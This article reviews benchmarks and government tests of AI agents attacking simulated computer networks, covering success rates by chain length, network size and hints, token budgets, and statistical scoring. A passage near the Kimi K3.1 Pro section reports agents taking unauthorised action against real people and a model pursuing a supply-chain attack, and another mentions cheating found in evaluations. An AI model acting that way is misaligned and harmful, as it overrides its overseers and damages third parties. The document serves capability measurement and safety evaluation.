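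The system then combined these records into chains of three. It rejected all but 1,840 of the 23,789 combinations before building anything. Finally, an agent with the recorded instructions attacked every candidate network, and 1,148 passed.

The last stage was necessary. In a separate sample of 200 candidates, 190 networks started up correctly, but the agent completed the attack on only 120, even with a diagnosis and another try after some failures. Checking only the machines and services would have let through 70 ranges with no demonstrated solution. Only 4% of the ranges built by combining flaws at random passed.

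### The design of RangeBench

The 1,148 ranges make up a benchmark called RangeBench. It has 287 attack chains, each placed in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Every chain crosses three network tiers and has one vulnerable machine in each. The larger networks add only background machines, so the chain stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent knew at the start. At the first level, with no hints, it received the address of the entry point and the final objective. The second level added a map of the network. The third, which amounts to full hints, added the target services, the known flaw in each and any credentials the attack required. No level included a working exploit.

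The agents tested were Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had one run per range and information level, limited to 300 turns and one hour.

### Chain length

The table shows how far the agents got with full hints. The paper gives the middle figure only for Kimi K3, but the others can be calculated from the paper's averages for progress along the chain.

| Agent | First machine | Second machine | Third machine | Footholds that led to a full solve |
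|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

A run can't count as reaching the third machine without reaching the first two, so these scores have to fall from left to right, and only the size of the fall is informative. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that gained a foothold failed to finish, which they call a "sustained-compromise gap".

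The independence baseline would predict much of that gap for any imperfect agent. Kimi K3 completed about 87% of the second steps it reached and 87% of the third steps. At those rates, about 76% of the runs that reach the second step would complete the third, which is almost exactly the observed figure. Over three steps, at least, the results show no sign that agents do worse as the chain goes on. All four agents did better on the later steps they reached than on the entry step. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, succeeded on 44% of entry steps, about 70% of second steps and 76% of third steps.

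That doesn't make chaining easy, because the runs that reach a later step are a favourable sample. Refusals and early exits count as failures, and they will often have ended runs at the entry step. The last step may also be easier because nothing further depends on it, so a more limited flaw is enough. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that runs would need to start from a standard foothold to separate the difficulty of later exploits from that of sustaining an attack.

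*CyberPersistBench* (2026) uses a similar design to test a different part of an intrusion. Its agents start after the break-in, so trouble getting in can't explain low scores. They have to keep their access through a series of disruptions to the system. Five frontier agents succeeded on 27.6% to 44.8% of the 203 core tasks, and on 5.5% to 13.3% of the tasks with active defences.

RangeBench also doesn't vary chain length. It measures progress along chains of three, so it can't show whether an agent's success rate per step would stay as high over ten or thirty steps.

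### Network size

The next table compares the same chains in networks of different sizes, again with full hints.

| Agent | 7 machines | 12 machines | 31 machines | 50 machines | Median minutes, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 33 to 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 34 to 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 36 to 64 |
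| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 19 to 35 |

Every agent scored about ten percentage points lower on the largest network than on the smallest. Jiang and colleagues' margin of error is wide enough to include zero effect, but it is a worst-case bound. A standard calculation would give a margin of seven or eight points.

Some of the loss probably comes from the one-hour limit. In the largest networks, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (including some overhead), so about half of their runs must have been close to the limit or over it. But GPT-5.6 Luna lost just as many points with a median of 35 minutes, so the limit can't explain the whole loss.

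The effect of network size is a little surprising, because full hints told the agents which services to attack. They could have ignored the other machines, yet their tool use rose by 51% to 74% in larger networks. The results by size cover only runs with full hints, so they probably understate the extra work a larger network creates for an attacker who has no hints and must search it.

### Finding a path and following one

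An agent with full hints mostly has to follow an attack path, while an agent without hints must also find it. Comparing their results gives a rough measure of how much of the difficulty lies in finding the path.

| Agent | No hints | Network map | Full hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

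Without hints, the agents completed about a fifth to a quarter as many ranges as they did with full hints. The network map made little difference. It shows which machines exist and how they connect, but not which are worth attacking.

Jiang and colleagues also published a collection of Kimi K3's runs, in which hints helped the model capture the first machine but helped considerably more inside the network. Without hints, the model captured the first machine in 46% of runs, and only a third of those went on to finish. With full hints, it captured the first machine in 74% of runs, and three quarters of those went on to finish.

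This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for size, because full hints combine several kinds of help. They include credentials that a real intruder would have to discover, which may be why the later steps improved so much. Naming a flaw can also help the model recall an exploit from its training data, which makes the step easier to carry out as well as to find. But the name is often not enough. On one challenge based on a publicly known flaw, Peng and colleagues found that about 57% of runs identified the flaw but failed to build a working attack. Adding the services, flaws and credentials one at a time would show which matters most.

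### AgentCyberRange

In one part of *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how hints affect agents' ability to find and exploit 110 flaws in 15 web applications. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, succeeded on 16.1% of the flaws when it had only the address of each site. Its score rose to 32.1% when it also knew which pages were vulnerable, and only slightly further, to 33.0%, when it also knew the type of flaw on each page.

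The other part has eight ranges that security experts designed, with 156 machines in total. Each range has 15 to 23 machines, but only 3 to 6 are on the attack path. Most of the rest are decoys. Some ranges also have antivirus software, machines that restart during the attack, or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Each agent had three attempts per range, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours.

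The table gives the average over the three attempts. The percentages correspond to fractions of 41 (31.7% is 13 out of 41), so they appear to be shares of target machines captured rather than ranges completed.

| Model | No hints | Network map | Map and known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
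| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

Naming the weaknesses helped agents more than the map, which again helped little. This fits the logs, in which Liu, Dai and colleagues saw agents spend many steps on machines with no usable weakness.

Hints multiplied DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 4.5 on RangeBench but only by 1.3 on these hand-built ranges. The scoring accounts for part of the difference. Suppose hints raised an agent's success rate on each of three consecutive steps from 50% to 65%. The full-solve rate would rise from 12.5% to about 27%, a factor of 2.2, but the average number of machines captured would rise only from about 0.9 to 1.35, a factor of 1.5. The defences and harder exploits in the hand-built ranges may account for the rest, since an agent still has to deal with them after a hint names the weakness.

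In one range, agents working without hints could take over a server that hosted the company's internal wiki. They then had to search the wiki for a password to the company's code archive, where the source code of another application revealed a flaw. No agent completed this path. After capturing the server, they didn't search it systematically, although the stored credentials were the main reason to capture it. A specialised penetration-testing agent failed in the same way.

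The best agents captured nearly everything on some ranges but got no further than the entry point on others. It is hard to say why, because the eight ranges differ in layout, software and defences.

### The same flaws, with and without a chain

The most direct test of chaining would use the same flaws twice, once with every machine directly reachable and once with the machines in a sequence. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close. Besides the firewall tasks that no agent solved, it has five tasks that require lateral movement, each with three known flaws. Four of these use the same three flaws as another task in which the agent can attack all three services directly. Seven models had up to five attempts at each task, with 150 steps per attempt.

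Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that chaining made the tasks harder, which is true of the two weaker models but not of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.210 on the tasks with direct access to zero on the chained ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 0.158 to 0.067. Claude scored 0.263 with direct access and 0.267 on the chained tasks. Its scores match 5 flags out of 19 and 4 out of 15, so one flag more or less would change the comparison.

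The two versions weren't identical either. In one chain, the researchers fixed a weakness that would have let the agent skip a login, so the agent had to use a password from the previous machine. That is a sensible way to enforce a chain, but it also changes the step. Some of the difficulty also came from having several targets rather than from chaining them. Several models exploited one flaw when the service containing it was the only target, but none did when that service was one of three they could reach directly.

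The models tested are now far behind the best ones, so the experiment's design is more useful than its results. Repeating it with a current model and more tasks, and measuring the success rate for each flaw on its own, could show how much chaining flaws lowers the success rate.

### What generated ranges leave out

RangeBench's careful control makes its networks regular. Every chain is a straight line of three steps through one of five basic layouts, with exactly one weak machine per tier. Real networks have branches, shortcuts and dead ends several steps long. An agent that learned the pattern, perhaps by training on similar ranges, could stop searching a tier as soon as it had captured one machine. Skandylas and Asplund (2026), in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, criticise an earlier generator for rearranging fixed fragments, which limits how much anyone can learn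 from a new scenario. Their own program generates the contents of each subsystem as well as the layout, and they have released 100,000 sample networks. RangeBench falls somewhere in between, since it arranges a fixed but fairly large stock of flaws.

RangeBench contains only chains that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete with instructions. Kimi K3 completed 12 of the 150 rejected candidates it tried, so some were workable but too hard for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leaving these out probably makes the scores a little too high.

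RangeBench uses only public flaws, because its generator needs a working copy of each one, so it can't test whether an agent would find an unknown flaw halfway through an intrusion. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes as large jumps in cyber ability above the earlier trend. Stronger models' performance might drop less as the network grows, or they might need fewer hints.

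Testing four agents at three information levels on 1,148 ranges takes 13,776 runs, which is presumably why each combination got only one run. That many runs is enough for a good average, but a single failure on a particular chain could be bad luck. The repeated runs in AgentCyberRange suggest that luck matters a lot. Without hints, GPT-5.5 captured 31.7% of the targets in an average attempt, but 43.9% in at least one of its three attempts.

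## What have the UK institute's simulated networks shown?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its ranges by hand, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of network size or hints, as they can with RangeBench. But AISI's ranges contain much longer attacks, and AISI has tested stronger models on them. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed its simulated company network for the first time, in three of ten runs. In December it reported that two newer models had completed a better-protected network in every run that finished.

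### Why AISI builds its own ranges

AISI started with capture-the-flag tasks, which a program can grade by checking for a hidden string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute was moving on from these tasks. People publish solutions to the public ones, so models may have seen the answers. The networks are usually flat, so every machine can reach every other and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Few tasks contain serious false trails, and hardly any include software to detect intruders. Most run only on Linux servers, so they don't test the skills an attacker needs against Windows.

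The existing ranges didn't suit AISI either. Some came from earlier reinforcement learning research, and others were for training people, often by demonstrating one weakness at a time. Attacking a real company network involves a lot of open-ended exploration, much of it too tedious for a competition. Ghanem suspected that realistic ranges were rare because people with the right skills were busy defending real networks.

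Ghanem also doubted that generated ranges could fill the gap. A program that assembles networks from a stock of weaknesses will have difficulty producing a coherent trail of clues, such as a document in one segment that reveals the layout of another. The wiki in AgentCyberRange was a hand-made clue of this kind.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 hosts in four segments. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens. In the April tests, models were still making progress as they approached that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised their scores.

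The steps are checkpoints in a mostly fixed sequence, and TechInformed notes that they don't take equal amounts of work. Later steps need longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 16 has passed half the checkpoints but probably done less than half the work.

Running a model on the range is cheap compared with hiring an expert for 20 hours. According to The Decoder, a run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

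AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It also has ordinary IT sections, and Mythos Preview got stuck in those when AISI tested it in April. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. PACEbench's firewall tasks had a similar problem.

### Results from April to July 2026

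The table shows how models did on The Last Ones, in the order in which the results appeared.

| Model | Results published | Average steps out of 32 | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | – | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

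Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs, three of which completed all 32. The other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's 16, so most of the newer model's advantage came from the three complete runs. The average doesn't show where the other seven runs stopped, or whether they stopped at the same place.

Reports disagree about how many full solves GPT-5.5 achieved in ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report that AISI's first figure, published at the end of April, was two. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news story about AISI's follow-up post in May, gives three. The Decoder, covering the same follow-up, describes a chart with results for "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so the later number may belong to a different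 version of the model. The difference matters little, because two solves in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also had similar scores on AISI's narrow tasks. Digital Watch reports that on the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.4 had not completed the range in ten runs, so both the narrow tasks and the range again ranked it below the two stronger models.

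Mythos Preview did far better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but that gap apparently made little difference on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5, like Kimi K3, could finish the range without top-level skill at developing exploits.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's announcement that the new version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The rise from three solves to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If two equally good versions produced nine solves in 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier version had failed to complete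 that network.

The independence baseline slightly overestimates how often models finish The Last Ones. If all 32 steps were equally hard, the models' average step counts would imply about 2 full solves in ten runs for Opus 4.6 (the actual number was 0), 2.5 for Kimi K3 (actual 1), 4.6 for Mythos Preview (actual 3) and 8 for the leading US models (actual 6 or 7). Chance could easily explain each shortfall, but every model fell short, as one would expect if the later steps are harder.

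AISI also tracks progress on its narrow tasks by estimating the length of task that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year rather than just under threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one. These estimates don't include the ranges, where two networks and a handful of models are too few to fit a trend. But the same two models were the first to complete The Last Ones, so the jump wasn't confined to the narrow tasks.

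By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, leaving little room to measure further progress. AISI had already written in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the most capable models, and that it planned to build harder ones.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built. It represents the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders followed many recognised good practices and used threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, then designing it to resist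 them.

The most important change in Zero Energy is that its builders tried to leave no route to compromise. On The Last Ones, an agent can rely on there being a solution because the designers put one there. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, gives the aim of the newer network as testing whether models can find and use an attack path by themselves when none was intentionally included.

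This makes the range more like a real network, but it leaves the designers without a reference path to check beforehand or to measure failed runs against. AISI could not be sure that Zero Energy was solvable until something had solved it. Before then, a failed run could mean that the model was too weak or that the network had no workable attack path.

Two models did. The table gives the results for the three OpenAI models AISI tested. The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

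| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solves | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would still give it a 92% success rate. With so few runs, even twelve solves out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

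Success rates can't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than its predecessor. Its typical run took a little over a third as long and cost about two fifths as much. Judging by the medians, both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

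AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-5.6 Sol, which could nearly complete The Last Ones in July, never solved Zero Energy, so a near-maximum score on the older range was a poor guide to performance on the newer one. The next generation of models solved it every time. No tested model had a success rate between these two, so Zero Energy can't show how gradual the improvement was.

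### What the Astra models did differently

According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before.

All of these help an agent chain steps together, because they help it recover when a step fails. If an agent works out why a tool failed and repairs it, its next attempt is different and could succeed. Testing hypotheses may also stop an agent from wrongly ruling out a server after one small mistake.

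But Zero Energy may also have brought out abilities that the earlier ranges didn't require. An agent can often get by with a known technique and an existing tool when designers have planted a weakness, but it has much more reason to experiment on a network with no intended route. Running the Astra models on The Last Ones and comparing their logs with those of older models would help show whether the behaviour is new or whether AISI had never tested for it.

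It is also unclear how far planning can be separated from technical skill here. GPT-6 Astra seldom fails at single steps, judging by ExploitBench and most of Irregular's Atomic Tasks, so it should complete much longer chains than earlier models even if it plans no better. No one has published success rates for Zero Energy's steps in isolation, so nobody can calculate its independence baseline.

### Safeguards off, no defenders and a head start

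AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. It tested this model and the other two with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do and rules out refusals as an explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. But, as AISI notes, the results don't show what somebody could do with the public version. AISI also judges that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

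Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that no security team was watching for the intruder. The typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted nearly two days, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice something. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about five hours.

The third caveat is that a setup mistake gave the models an unintended foothold inside the network. The RangeBench results suggest that gaining the first foothold can be one of the harder parts of an intrusion. If the Astra models would otherwise have had to gain it themselves, their success rate on the full attack can't be higher than their success rate at getting in, which the test didn't measure.

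The result still has some value despite the mistake, because the models had to get from the foothold to the final objective through a network that its builders had tried to secure. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, and if so, the head start wasn't enough by itself. AISI could settle the question by fixing the mistake and running the test again.

The foothold also illustrates a general difficulty with ranges that have no planted path. On The Last Ones, evaluators can compare a successful run with the route they designed and examine any departure. On Zero Energy, every route is unplanned, so evaluators have to decide whether an agent exploited a weakness that a real company might have or one that exists only because of how they built the simulation. This is a realistic concern because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

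### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, all with stronger security measures than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, which is presumably Zero Energy. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

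One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company network hardened to a basic standard. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the builders disabled some weaker login methods. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports three full solves in ten attempts, with successful runs costing about $42 each. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker would still spend only about $140 on average for each success.

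A model that solves three in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so two models could get similar results on Doing Life and still differ considerably. The comparison is more convincing because the models performed similarly on all three cyber ranges.

Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones in July, but Doing Life seems to have been much harder for it. Basic security measures may well explain the difference, since AISI set out to add them. The two hand-built ranges also differ in other ways, though, so AISI would have to run the same network with and without the measures to find out.

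Both models used the same scaffold and had no internet access. AISI had reason to be careful about access because, in an earlier cyber evaluation, its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. In October, it announced changes to the security of its testing environment.

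The conditions differed in one respect. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so this probably didn't affect the comparison. The difference is important in practice, though, because Anthropic can keep safeguards on the models it hosts, while anybody can remove them from a model whose weights have been published, and the developer can't recall that model.

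For this reason, AISI tracks how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, so the gap has stayed about the same.

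AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra by late September 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model able to complete Zero Energy could appear in the first half of 2027. This extrapolation is rough because the Astra models improved on their predecessor more abruptly than earlier models had, and a model that matches Mythos 5 may still be far behind the Astra models.

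## How should a multi-step result be scored and reported?

AISI reported the average number of steps completed and the number of full solves for Mythos Preview's first ten runs on The Last Ones. It could also have reported the furthest step reached in any run, the model's consistency or the cost of each solve. The choice of measure can change which of two agents ranks higher, and all of these measures depend on how long the evaluator let the agent work.

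### Steps and full solves

If no agent can finish a range, a pass-or-fail score is zero for all of them. Hidden-string tasks have the same problem, and Ghanem describes evaluators reading logs to see how far each agent got. Counting steps is more systematic, but an average step count can hide the most important difference between two agents. Here are two invented agents on a 32-step range.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
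|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in each run | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 4 in five runs, 32 in five runs |
| Average | 18 | 18 |
| Furthest step | 22 | 32 |
| Full solves | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Agent A always gets stuck somewhere in the middle. Agent B fails early half the time, but it finishes whenever it gets past the fourth step. An attacker who could try again would much prefer B. The median is also 18 for both agents, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

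The furthest step does distinguish them, but it tends to be higher for an agent with more runs. An agent with a 10% chance of finishing has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs, but only 41% in five. This matters for AISI's April chart of The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview had ten runs at the full budget and Claude Opus 4.5 had five. The shaded band around each line runs from the worst run to the best, so it also tends to widen with more runs.

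An average also ignores how much work each step takes. Suppose an expert needs 4 hours for the first 16 steps of a 32-step range and 16 hours for the last 16, with the time spread evenly within each half. Improving from step 8 to step 16 represents two hours of expert work and improving from step 24 to step 32 represents eight, yet both add eight to the average. Weighting steps by time would help, but someone would have to time each one. Publishing the step at which each run stopped is easier.

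### Reliability over repeated runs

If an agent finishes a range with probability p and its runs are independent, it finishes at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and in all k runs with probability pᵏ. For p = 30% and k = 5, these are 83% and 0.2%. The higher figure matters if an attacker can retry freely, and the lower one if the agent has to work every time. Singer and colleagues' main success measure on MHBench was whether an agent succeeded in at least one of its runs.

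*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from repeated runs on 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Retrying helped less than that because the agent could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The same could happen on a cyber range if an agent keeps failing because it lacks a particular skill.

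An agent can also be consistent in one respect but not another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in outcome, path taken and resources used. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved Zero Energy every time, but its fastest run took about a third as long as its median run.

### What ten runs can establish

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. The textbook version for x solves in n runs, with p̂ = x/n, is

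p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The textbook 95% confidence interval works badly for small samples. For one solve in ten attempts, it runs from −9% to 29%. For twelve in twelve, it has zero width, which would mean the agent could never fail. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found by simulation that even with 100 questions, the interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

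They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also adopts for pass-or-fail results. The Wilson interval contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The difference is that the margin depends on the candidate rate p instead of the observed one.

| Full solves | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
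| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

An older method, Clopper-Pearson, is more cautious and gives somewhat wider intervals, such as 7% to 65% for three solves in ten.

Mythos Preview's two versions solved The Last Ones in three and six of ten runs, results too close to separate. The difference between Kimi K3, which solved it once, and the best US model, which solved it seven times, is clearer. If two equally good models produced eight solves in 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as one to seven would happen about 2% of the time. When Kimi K3 is compared with the model that had six solves, the figure is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

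Two models can differ in success rate even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for 6 of 10 and 12 of 12 overlap slightly, but if both results came from the same range, two equally capable models would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. With ten runs each, a model needs at least five solves for this kind of test to distinguish it from a model with none. Mythos Preview's first three solves therefore didn't establish a higher success rate than Opus 4.6's, but they did prove that it could finish the range, since one genuine solve is enough to prove that.

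These intervals cover only random variation between runs on one range. The success rate could be very different on another range, and more runs on the first would not show this. Ten runs of 32 steps are also not 320 independent observations, because a run that stops at step 17 never attempts the remaining 15.

### Token budgets

AISI and Irregular tested how much a larger budget helps on isolated security tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

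In the post's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds around 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, gaining the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

Token budgets matter even more for long attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that no model had completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no full solves, even for models that succeed more than half the time with 100 million. Ten of these shorter runs would not have produced a solve either, although together they use as many tokens as one run of 100 million.

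AISI also compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low budget can also make progress look slower than it is. If an agent's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

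Two token budgets with the same number may differ in size because they count tokens differently. CAISI uses weighted tokens, which its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines as the sum of all output tokens, 23% of unique input tokens and 2% of total input tokens. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, but rereading brings its total input to 30 million, it has used 200,000 + 230,000 + 600,000 = 1.03 million weighted tokens, or 30.2 million by a plain count.

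### Cost per solve

Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Unlike the average cost of a successful run, this includes the money spent on failures. As the budget increases, this cost per solve usually falls and then rises again, because very short runs rarely succeed and, in very long runs, a lot of money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on Cybench with a spending cap per attempt. Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%, and its cost per solve from $1.03 to $1.45. The additional solves cost, on average, about four and a half times as much as those under the lower cap. The most economical budget for an attacker may therefore be too low for an evaluator to find out what a model can do.

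A cost per solve is misleading if it is reported without the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve in the study, at $0.42, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges because it refused 90.6% of the attempts. Those refusals cost almost nothing, so they barely raised its cost per solve.

Some comparisons avoid the problem by counting only tasks that both models solve. CAISI (2026) did this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. This is a fair way to compare efficiency on those tasks, but it leaves out the cost of the tasks each model failed.

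### The 400-point scale

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also placed models on a single scale of cyber ability, using an approach inspired by item response theory. Exam designers developed this theory to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. Such an increase would raise a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 91%, but only from 1% to about 9%, or from 99% to 99.9%. CAISI's May report described 200 points as a threefold change, which matches this scale after rounding, since √10 is about 3.2.

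In that report, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 for overall ability and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

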